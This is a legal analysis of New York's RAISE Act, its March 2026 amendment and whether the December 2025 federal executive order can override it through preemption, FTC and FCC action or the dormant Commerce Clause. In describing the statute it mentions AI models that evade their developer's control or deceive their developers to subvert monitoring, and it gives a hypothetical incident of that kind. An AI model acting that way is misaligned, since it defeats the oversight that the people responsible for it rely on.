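# New York's RAISE Act and the December 2025 federal order against state AI laws

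## The executive order, the New York law and the eight days between them

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) is a New York State law about the most powerful general-purpose AI models, which the industry calls frontier models. It requires the companies that train them to publish safety plans, report on the risks they find, and tell the state quickly about serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025. A March 2026 amendment replaced its text, and the new text takes effect on 1 January 2027.

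President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 (the December order) eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order directs federal agencies to sue states over their AI laws, withhold money from states that have them, and work towards a single national rule in their place. How much of this can affect the New York law depends on how American law divides power between the federal government and the states.

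### What an executive order can do to a state law

American states legislate on their own authority, but the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". A valid federal law therefore displaces a state law that conflicts with it or that enters a field reserved to federal control. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress can preempt state law explicitly, by stating in a statute that states may not regulate some subject. A federal law can also preempt state law without saying so, if the intent to displace it is implicit (Adkins and Pepper, *Federal Preemption*, 2023).

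An earlier edition of the same guide, the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), divides implied preemption into two kinds. Field preemption applies where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that it leaves no room for state law. Conflict preemption applies where nobody could obey both laws, or where the state law is an obstacle to what Congress meant to achieve. If Congress forbade AI companies to disclose the incidents that New York orders them to report, no company could comply with both laws, and the New York requirement would be preempted.

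All of these require a federal law to displace the state one. According to Mondaq's *Executive order on AI policy sets up likely litigations*, that law must be a statute, or an agency rule that has the force of law because Congress clearly gave the agency the power to make it. An executive order is an instruction from the President to the officials who work under him, so it is neither. This order does not itself preempt, repeal or invalidate any state AI law, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *March 2026 federal deadlines that will reshape the AI regulatory landscape*. Every state AI law in force on 10 December 2025 was therefore still in force on 12 December.

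The President can direct his officials to look for a federal law that overrides state AI laws, or for a constitutional argument against them that needs no statute. Either way, the government or a company has to persuade a judge. One constitutional argument rests on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer from that power that state laws may not discriminate against interstate commerce or unduly burden it, even where Congress has not acted. Another argument rests on the First Amendment, which protects people from forced speech as well as from censorship. A legal duty to publish or report information can look like forced speech.

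### How the two signings came about

Congress declined twice in 2025 to block state AI laws. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them as part of that year's budget legislation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in the middle of the year to remove it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had championed the moratorium in the Senate. Legislators later kept similar language out of the annual defence bill. According to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026), this second refusal prompted the administration to act alone instead of waiting for Congress.

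The New York bill was moving through Albany in the same months. State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it on 27 March 2025, and Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) lists seventeen Senate sponsors, two of them Republicans. Both houses passed the bill on 12 June, but it did not reach the governor until December, according to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025).

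By then California had its own law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom had signed on 29 September 2025. Hochul used it as her model and opened negotiations with an almost identical text, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). After a near-stalemate, the legislators accepted California's framework with a few stronger terms, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

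Hochul nevertheless signed the bill on 19 December as the legislature had passed it in June. A New York governor can agree to sign a bill, instead of vetoing it, on condition that legislators promptly amend it. This is called a chapter amendment, and Berman and Oberfield describe Hochul as an active user of the device. Her approval message objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" and announced the agreement to change it. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* likewise treats passage of the agreed amendments as a condition of her approval.

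For some months the law on the books differed from the law that everyone expected, so accounts from that winter need careful reading. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, by Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, had to rely on press reports of the deal, and its summary lists duties from the June text alongside penalties from the agreement.

Gounardes introduced the replacement as S. 8828. The printed bill is dated 8 January 2026, but the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 6 January. The Assembly passed the bill on 11 March. According to the action log in BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), it went to the governor on 20 March and became Chapter 96 of the year's laws on 27 March. Davis Polk and Wiley also give 27 March as the date Hochul signed it.

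The federal and state timetables nearly coincided. On 9 January, the day after the date on S. 8828, Attorney General Pam Bondi created the Justice Department unit that the order called for. The order's 90-day deadlines fell on 11 March, the day the Assembly voted.

The June text was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which by a simple count was 19 March 2026. Eight days later, Hochul signed the amendment that moved the start to 1 January 2027. The June text therefore appears to have been in force for about a week in March before the amendment suspended it. As of early December 2026, neither version binds anyone. The amended law will replace the June text on 1 January.

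The legislature had passed the RAISE Act six months before Hochul signed it in December, and Newsom had signed the Californian law on which she modelled its replacement ten weeks before Trump signed the order. The December signing could still be read as a reply to Trump. Berman and Oberfield called it "an ostensible act of defiance", and Hochul wrote on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI".

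### The December order, section by section

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the official text in the Federal Register, has nine sections. In section 1, Trump gives three reasons for the order. The first is that state-by-state regulation creates a patchwork of fifty regimes and makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. The second is that state laws increasingly require companies to embed "ideological bias" in their models. His example is a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he says may force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The third is that state laws sometimes regulate beyond the state's borders, impinging on interstate commerce. The complaint about bias hardly applies to New York's law, which does not tell developers what their models may output. The other two complaints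 fit it better.

Section 2 of the order is a single sentence that makes it US policy to sustain and enhance the country's global AI dominance through "a minimally burdensome national policy framework". Much of the order depends on that phrase, because a state law becomes a target by conflicting with it, and it is vague enough that officials will largely decide for themselves which laws conflict.

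Section 3 of the order gives the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge in court state AI laws that conflict with the policy in section 2. The task force can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment. It cannot win a case just by showing that a law conflicts with the section 2 policy, because a presidential policy does not bind a state.

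Section 4 gives the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish an evaluation that identifies "onerous" state AI laws and those the Task Force should take up. At a minimum, the evaluation must identify laws that require AI models to alter their truthful outputs, and laws that may compel developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

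Section 5 requires the Commerce Department to declare states with those onerous laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, as far as federal law allows. BEAD is the $42.45 billion federal programme of broadband grants to states, and non-deployment funds are what remains after a state has paid to build its networks. Every other agency must review its discretionary grants and decide whether it can attach similar conditions, including a binding promise by the state not to enforce its AI law while the grant runs.

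Section 6 requires the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding within 90 days after the Commerce Department publishes its list. The proceeding will decide whether to adopt a single federal rule on what AI developers report and disclose, which would override conflicting state laws. Section 7 requires the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, to issue a policy statement within 90 days of the order. The statement must explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

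Section 8 requires two White House advisers to draft a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal framework that preempts conflicting state laws. They may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, AI computing and data-centre infrastructure, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. The section leaves room for other exceptions but does not list safety rules for frontier models. The exceptions limit only what the advisers may recommend, so they do not protect any law from the lawsuits and funding conditions. Section 9 contains the standard closing terms, including a requirement that officials carry out the order consistently with applicable law.

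Colorado's is the only state law that Trump names in the order. Timing only partly explains why he left out New York's, since he also left out California's SB 53, which had been law since September. But in sections 4 and 6 he singles out disclosure and reporting duties, which make up most of the New York law. Levi and colleagues expected the Commerce Department to consider the act burdensome and thought a federal lawsuit likely. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that the New York and California laws "could be prime targets". These were law firms' forecasts for their clients, made while the agencies were still at an early stage.

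### What the amended law requires

*An Act to amend the general business law* (S. 8828, New York State Senate, 2026) sorts companies by the computation used to train their models and by revenue. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that companies that only use another company's model or build products on it fall outside both definitions.

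The law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". It therefore covers a company in San Francisco that offers its model to New Yorkers. Accredited New York universities are exempt for academic research, and so is the Empire AI consortium.

Most of the duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do at least one of three things in the incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer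 or user. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage, and information that anyone could find elsewhere does not count as a risk from the model.

The central duty falls on large developers alone. Each must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes in detail how it handles catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover, among other things:

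- the thresholds by which the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, and the mitigations it then applies;
- its use of outside assessors;
- the security of unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model;
- the risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

The statute lets large developers set their own thresholds and choose their own mitigations, and the state can then hold them to those standards. Developers must review their frameworks every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

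Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report must include a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document many AI companies already release with a new model, meets the requirement if it contains the same information. Developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law, but they must describe and justify the redactions where those concerns permit and keep the full version for five years.

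Some of the reporting goes only to the state and is confidential. Every three months, or on another schedule that the state accepts, a large developer must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Every frontier developer must also report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and death or injury after someone steals or tampers with model weights or after a developer loses control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, even if no one is injured, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury,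 the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The state office that receives the incident reports may accept compliance with a federal reporting standard instead of its own if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. Davis Polk notes that no such standard exists yet.

Large developers must also register by filing a disclosure statement, and may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current one. The statement names everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of a privately held company, or at least 50 per cent of a publicly traded one. Companies must renew it every two years, or sooner if the facts change. Registered companies share the cost of the office that oversees them. Failing to file, or to correct false information, can cost a company $1,000 a day.

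The state attorney general must sue to obtain the main penalties. A court may impose up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. These amounts are maximums, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes fines "starting at" $1 million. The fines apply to four failings: not publishing or sending a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, not reporting an incident, and not following one's own framework. Only large developers face these fines, so a smaller company that ignores its reporting duties breaks the law but faces no stated penalty.

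The amended law penalizes developers for failing to make required disclosures, making false statements or breaking their commitments. It creates no right for private parties to sue and leaves liability for damage from AI systems to other law. This is narrower than the liability described in Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025), which reported when Hochul signed the act that developers would be liable for cyberattacks and other destructive events that their systems enable.

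Two other provisions are relevant to any court challenge. The office may make rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so the duties could grow after January. If a court strikes down one part of the law, a severability clause keeps the rest in force.

New York has spent the autumn of 2026 preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. The oversight office, which is part of the Department of Financial Services, got its first full-time employee in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire* (2026). It opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to pursue violations, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. A proposed successor bill,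 described in StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing power available to AI companies.

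## Whether existing federal law or agency action overrides the New York law

As of early December 2026, no federal statute or regulation appears to displace any part of the amended law. Congress has passed nothing on the safety of frontier models. Trump told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to explore what they could do under existing statutes, which let the FTC police deceptive business practices and the FCC regulate telecommunications. The FTC has published a draft statement, and the FCC seems not to have begun. Neither agency looks likely to override the New York law, because the FTC's theory concerns a different kind of law and the FCC probably has no power over AI models.

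### Express, field and conflict preemption

A judge would first look for a federal statute that expressly forbids states to regulate the subject. The federal cigarette-labelling law, for example, bars any state "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" in the advertising of properly labelled packets. In a letter to the FTC for 21 attorneys general, including New York's, the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) contrasted that clause with the FTC Act, which has no equivalent. No federal statute has such a clause for AI models either, and Congress twice declined to enact one in 2025.

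Nuclear safety is the standard example of field preemption. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the federal government occupied that field because Congress had put the construction and operation of reactors under a federal licensing commission. Congress has not set up anything comparable for frontier AI.

A government lawyer could still argue that the federal interest is dominant, because the amended law's definition of catastrophic risk covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. I expect that argument to fail while there is no federal scheme, since states ordinarily protect their residents from physical harm. The law also does not cover the government's own work. In the text published by the New York State Senate, only a nongovernmental "person" can be a frontier developer, and risks from "lawful activity of the federal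 government" do not count as catastrophic risks.

Conflict preemption is the more practical threat to the New York law. In its strict form, it applies only when a developer cannot obey both federal and state law, and no general federal rule forbids a developer to publish a safety framework or report an incident to a state. Federal secrecy rules come closest, but the amended law removes most of that problem by letting developers redact published documents to protect national security or comply with any federal law.

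However, the redaction clause does not cover the confidential incident reports and risk summaries that go to the state office. If an incident involved classified information, the developer could face a conflict between federal secrecy law and the state reporting requirement. The conflict would probably be narrow, because the state's incident form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the model was in internal use. If even that information were classified, federal law would excuse the developer from disclosing it, and the rest of the New York law would still apply.

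Federal lawyers have more room to argue the looser form of conflict preemption, in which a state law obstructs what Congress meant to achieve. Congress's purposes are broader than its specific commands, but the lawyers still have to find the purpose in a statute.

### Why a policy of light regulation does not preempt

The December order's policy of "minimally burdensome" national rules does not count as federal law under the Supremacy Clause, which covers the Constitution, federal laws and treaties. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers. If the policy did count, it would be easy to argue that the amended New York law obstructs it, since the law plainly adds some burden.

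Presidential policy has overridden state law in one line of cases, which involved a disclosure law. California had required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs make claims. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck the law down because it interfered with settlements the President had negotiated with Germany and other governments.

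The administration could try to extend that reasoning to AI, because the order describes "a race with adversaries for supremacy". But the order is not based on an agreement with a foreign government, and the Supreme Court has read the older cases narrowly. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), it refused to let a presidential memorandum override Texas's rules of criminal procedure, even though the memorandum was meant to carry out a judgment of the International Court of Justice.

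The order must therefore rely on an existing statute or regulation. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, doubted that the Justice Department would find much to rely on. Companies have a strong incentive to challenge an expensive state law that federal regulations already preempt, yet in December 2025 he knew of no such suit against the most prominent state AI laws.

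### The FTC and "truthful outputs"

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The theory behind the policy statement that the December order demanded is a form of conflict preemption. Under this theory, if a state law makes a company distort its model's answers in a way that deceives its customers, the company cannot obey both that law and Section 5, so Section 5 overrides the state law.

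The FTC's policy statement was due on 11 March 2026. It had not appeared by late April, when an FTC spokesman said it would come out "very soon", according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). The commission voted 2 to 0 in early July to release a draft, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and took comments until 31 July. There appears to be no final version as of early December.

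The draft reasons that AI companies have led consumers to expect, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems will try to give them what they ask for accurately. A company that secretly steers its model towards another objective may therefore be deceiving them, and under the draft, following a state law is no defence. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026), the FTC's main example is Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which Colorado had already rewritten in May. The agency fears that developers will distort their models' answers to avoid liability for unequal effects on protected groups. The FTC's announcement described such a law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

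A company can avoid the problem by telling users what its model prioritizes. Reed Smith, another law firm, reads the draft as requiring repeated, clear and conspicuous disclosure, so a line in the terms of service may not be enough.

#### What the statement could do in court

A policy statement tells the public how an agency reads a statute, but it does not bind a court. The Food and Drug Administration once declared in the preamble to a rule that its approval of drug labels preempted certain state lawsuits. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave that declaration no weight. The Court also found that the manufacturer could have complied with both state and federal law, because federal law allowed it to add a stronger warning to its label. An AI company could likewise comply with both the New York law and federal law if adding a notice would satisfy the FTC.

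The FTC can also write binding rules on deceptive practices through a slower procedure, though the July draft is not one of them. A binding rule could override a state law that actually conflicted with it.

The attorneys general quoted the agency's concession that the FTC Act "does not expressly preempt state law". They also cited *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency can preempt state law only within the authority Congress has given it.

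Groups that rarely agree about regulation raised similar objections. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank generally wary of government control of technology, had warned the FTC in March that Section 5 "by its terms, preempts no state law". The International Center for Law & Economics, which favours market solutions, told the agency that state AI laws generally do not make it impossible to comply with the FTC Act. The digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) argued that the proposal exceeds the commission's authority and itself violates the First Amendment. I find the argument about authority persuasive, and it would hold even for a state law that did regulate outputs.

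Bullock expects litigants to cite the statement anyway. He found no case in which the FTC had used the deception ban to preempt a state civil-rights or consumer-protection law.

#### Whether a disclosure law alters outputs

If a court accepted the FTC's whole theory, it would matter whether the New York law makes companies change what their models tell users. Most of the law's duties concern documents that a company's staff write about a model, such as the framework, the transparency report and the incident reports, and a developer could meet all of those duties without changing the model's answers.

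The framework does indirectly affect outputs. A large developer must describe how it reduces catastrophic risk and then do what it described. If it writes that its models will refuse to help design a pathogen and then releases one that helps, New York can fine it, and state law thereby enforces a restriction on outputs.

That still falls well short of forced deception, because the developer chose and published the restriction itself, and a refusal is not a false answer. The draft seems to leave room for such safeguards, since the law firm Spencer Fane reports that blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks raise no issue for the FTC. The FTC may want a more prominent disclosure than a framework on a corporate website, but the New York law does not stop a developer from also putting a notice in the product. The law's own ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic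 risk has the same aim as Section 5.

Arnold & Porter thinks the FTC could fall back on the looser obstruction argument that state laws make undisclosed distortion more likely by pressing developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to explain to users. That argument might have some force against Colorado's law, but it fits New York's poorly because the New York law requires developers to explain what they do.

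### The FCC and a federal disclosure standard

The order's instruction to the FCC relates much more closely to the New York law. The agency is to consider a federal standard that would cover the same subjects as New York's reporting and publication duties. Bullock expected the New York and California laws to be among the intended targets.

The FCC's 90-day period begins only when the Commerce Department publishes its list of onerous state laws, and Commerce missed the March deadline for that list. In June, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported that only the Justice Department had completed its assigned work on time.

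The FCC could start a proceeding without waiting for the list. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, said in December 2025, "We're going to initiate a proceeding," FedScoop reported. He added that the agency was open-minded about where it would lead. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the proceeding has started. Opening it would not displace any state law. The commission would still have to take comments, adopt a binding standard and defend it in court, and the standard would override only the state duties that conflicted with it.

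Some accounts confuse this with an earlier FCC inquiry, from September 2025, into obstacles to building wired networks, which also raised the possibility of preempting state AI laws. Robinson+Cole's *State AG's Oppose FCC's Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* lists 23 attorneys general, from both parties, who wrote to oppose the idea on 17 December 2025. New York's was not among them. They argued that none of the state laws at issue was "remotely related to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks", according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*. The privacy group EPIC (2026) told the FCC that Congress had not given the agency jurisdiction to preempt such laws. EPIC was still making this argument in late November 2026, according to the headline of Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President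 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

#### Whether the FCC has authority over AI models

The FCC's main regulatory power under the Communications Act is over telecommunications services, which, roughly, carry a customer's messages from one place to another without changing them. A language model composes text, and reaching users over a network does not make it a telecommunications service, just as it does not make a newspaper's website one.

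Carr has cited section 253 of the Communications Act, which he said lets the FCC step in when state or local law blocks "modern infrastructure". Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* quotes the section's actual wording, which concerns state laws that prohibit an entity from providing a "telecommunications service". The New York law's requirement to publish a safety framework does not prohibit anyone from providing such a service.

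The FCC can sometimes use what lawyers call ancillary authority to regulate matters next to its main subject, when necessary to carry out a task Congress gave it. Courts have kept this authority fairly close to transmission itself. In *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), a federal appeals court refused to let the agency require anti-copying technology in television sets, because the technology operated after the broadcast had arrived. Training a model and reporting on its dangers, as a developer would, are even further removed from transmission.

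Bullock adds that agencies now have more trouble persuading judges to accept creative readings of old statutes. The Supreme Court has ended judicial deference to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear laws, and it requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency takes on a question of major economic or political importance. Bullock quotes a paper by Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preempting state AI laws but still concluded that it was "highly unlikely the FCC will succeed".

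The Defense Production Act, which lets the government gather information from industry, offers a somewhat better basis for federal reporting duties. Under President Biden, a bureau of the Commerce Department tried to use it to make frontier developers report to the bureau. Bullock knows of no comparable power that the FCC could use. If Commerce tried again and succeeded, developers would have to report to the federal government, but that duty alone would not stop them from also reporting to New York.

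### The New York broadband case

New York has already won a case about whether a federal agency can preempt state law in an area it has no power to regulate. In 2021 the state required internet providers to offer low-income households basic broadband for no more than $15 a month, or faster service for $20. Trade associations sued, and a federal trial judge blocked the law. In April 2024 a divided panel of the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, reversed that decision in *New York State Telecommunications Association v. James*.

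The associations argued both field preemption and conflict preemption. The court rejected the field preemption argument because the Communications Act does not completely exclude states from setting rates for interstate communications.

The conflict argument rested on a 2018 FCC order that classified broadband as a lightly regulated "information service". The associations said that New York's price cap undermined the federal decision not to regulate prices. But the court reasoned that the FCC had given up its own power to regulate broadband prices when it chose that classification, and that an agency cannot exclude states from an area it has no power to regulate. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2024, and the law took effect the next month.

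The same reasoning applies to an FCC standard for AI disclosures. If the Communications Act does not empower the agency to require disclosures from AI developers, the agency also cannot stop New York from requiring them. Adopting a deliberately minimal federal standard, or declaring that disclosure is best left unregulated, would not change this. The associations relied on a federal preference for light regulation, as the December order does, and the court gave that preference no effect without a grant of authority to support it.

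New York's position on AI is stronger in one respect than its position on broadband was, because the FCC has never regulated AI models. It had regulated broadband for several years before 2018 and then gave up that power.

The decision does not address whether the FCC has power over AI, so a court that found such power could uphold an FCC standard without contradicting it. The decision binds federal trial courts in New York, but a challenge to an FCC order goes directly to a court of appeals, which might not be the Second Circuit. The choice of court may matter little, since the federal appeals court in Washington adopted the same principle in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019). According to Public Knowledge, every court to consider the question since the FCC's 2018 reclassification has agreed, but the group warns that the current Supreme Court may not feel bound by precedent.

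### The 2026 federal arrangements for frontier models

While the agencies were missing their deadlines, the White House began dealing directly with frontier developers. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to set up a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis. Because the framework is voluntary, it creates no federal duty that the New York law could obstruct.

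A company could also meet both timetables if early access were compulsory. New York requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, and its definition of "deploy" excludes giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A company could therefore let federal testers examine a model for 30 days and not owe New York a transparency report until release.

The federal government has used binding power at least once, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced Claude models. The models became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. The attorneys general cited the episode in their letter to the FTC as proof that the federal government itself restricts models to protect the public.

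A federal statute authorizes export controls, so they can override state law. But New York does not require anyone to release a model or keep one on the market, so a company that withdraws a model on a federal order breaks no New York rule. A conflict would arise only if that order also barred the company from disclosing something New York requires it to report.

In September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. These commitments overlap with the New York law, which requires large developers to describe their internal governance and use of outside assessors in a framework. A company can hire one auditor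 to meet its voluntary commitment and describe the same arrangement in its New York framework. The framework must also explain how the company incorporates national standards, so the standards due in January may well end up in documents that New York enforces.

If Congress or an agency with the necessary authority turned the Accord into binding rules, courts would have to compare the duties in those rules with the duties in New York's law. Until then, the administration can argue that the state legislature should repeal the law as redundant, but a judge can't strike it down on that ground.

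### Where the New York law accepts federal rules

Section 1422, subdivision 8, of S. 8828 lets the state office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an acceptable substitute for New York's incident-reporting rule. The federal document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to New York's or stricter. It does not have to require any report to New York, and since guidance qualifies, it does not have to be legally binding.

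Under subdivision 9, a developer that wants to use a designated federal standard declares this to the office. Meeting the federal standard then counts as meeting New York's, as long as the developer sends copies of its reports to the state at the same time as it sends them to the federal government. A developer that does this violates New York law if it fails to meet the federal standard. If the federal rule later weakens and no longer qualifies, subdivision 10 requires the office to withdraw the designation.

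The office "may" designate a standard but does not have to, and the standard would substitute only for incident reports. Large developers would still have to produce a framework, transparency reports and summaries of internal risk, and register with New York.

Neither section 1425 nor section 1426, which cover scope and exceptions, exempts a company because a federal agency also supervises it. Under section 1424, New York's duties are cumulative with those under other law, so a developer may have to answer to more than one authority.

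Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, a large developer determines that a model in internal use has deceived its monitors, outside any test, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Nobody is hurt and no danger is imminent. New York requires a report within 72 hours, by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. If a federal rule, which does not exist today, also required a report to a federal agency within 48 hours, that report would be due by 9 a.m. on Wednesday.

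If New York has not designated the federal rule, the developer files two reports, one by Wednesday and one by Thursday. This is inconvenient, but the developer can obey both laws, so there is no impossibility. If New York has designated the rule and the developer has opted into it, the developer files one report by Wednesday and copies it to the state. Opting in carries a risk because a report sent at noon on Wednesday, which would have been early under New York's own deadline, would be late under both systems. The state attorney general could then seek a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation.

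Now suppose the federal rule allows 15 days. New York could hardly treat that as substantially equivalent to its own 72-hour deadline, so the developer would report to the state by Thursday and to the federal government by 16 March. The longer federal deadline would not override New York's shorter one unless Congress, or an agency acting within its powers, had made the federal rule exclusive. If a valid federal law barred the developer from telling any state about the incident, the developer could not obey both laws, and New York's reporting duty would not apply to that incident.

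## Whether the law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce

A dormant Commerce Clause challenge to the entire amended law would probably fail. A developer whose model reached New York against its wishes would have a better case, though a win would help only developers in the same position. No court appears to have ruled on either question as of early December 2026, a few weeks before the law takes effect.

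A Commerce Clause claim suits the administration because, unlike a preemption claim, it needs no federal statute, and the administration has none to rely on. A challenger can claim that the law discriminates against out-of-state firms, regulates conduct outside New York, or burdens interstate commerce far more than it benefits New York residents. The Second Circuit treats any one of these as enough to strike down a state law, but in 2023 the Supreme Court made the last two much harder to prove.

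### What the Supreme Court decided about pork

California's Proposition 12 bans in-state sales of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to lie down, stand up or turn around in, or from the offspring of those pigs. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. Two farm groups sued, and in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of their case by five votes to four.

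The groups admitted that the law treated Californian farmers no better than anyone else. They argued for an almost automatic rule against state laws that have the practical effect of controlling commerce elsewhere, and all nine justices rejected it. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that many state laws, maybe most, influence behaviour in other states. He gave the example of state income taxes, which lead some people and companies to move.

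The groups had relied on *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law requiring out-of-state beer merchants to affirm that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in neighbouring states. The Court had used broad language about the law's "practical effect" on commerce outside Connecticut. Gorsuch kept the result but narrowed the reason to protectionism, saying that Connecticut had deprived businesses and consumers in other states of their competitive advantages. *Healy* still bars laws that tie local prices to prices elsewhere, but it no longer supports a general rule against out-of-state effects.

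*Edgar v. MITE* (1982) retains more of its force. A plurality of the justices had refused to enforce an Illinois securities law that directly regulated transactions wholly outside Illinois, between people with no connection to the state. Gorsuch distinguished that law from Proposition 12, which covers only pork that companies choose to sell in California. He added that the limit in *MITE* may come from the territorial reach of state power rather than the Commerce Clause. Under either reading, a state law that directly regulates outsiders' conduct beyond the state's borders remains open to constitutional challenge.

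The farm groups' other argument rested on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered that cantaloupes grown in the state be packed there, which would have forced one grower to build an unneeded $200,000 packing plant. The Supreme Court struck down the order and set out the test now called Pike balancing, under which an even-handed law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". In *Ross*, the majority described *Pike* mainly as a way to detect hidden protectionism, but left room for other claims. The justices split over whether the farm groups' claim could go ahead.

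| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an almost automatic rule against laws with out-of-state effects? | None | All nine |
| Can judges weigh Proposition 12's costs against its benefits? | Roberts, Alito, Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |
| Did the farm groups plausibly allege a substantial burden? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson, Barrett | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |

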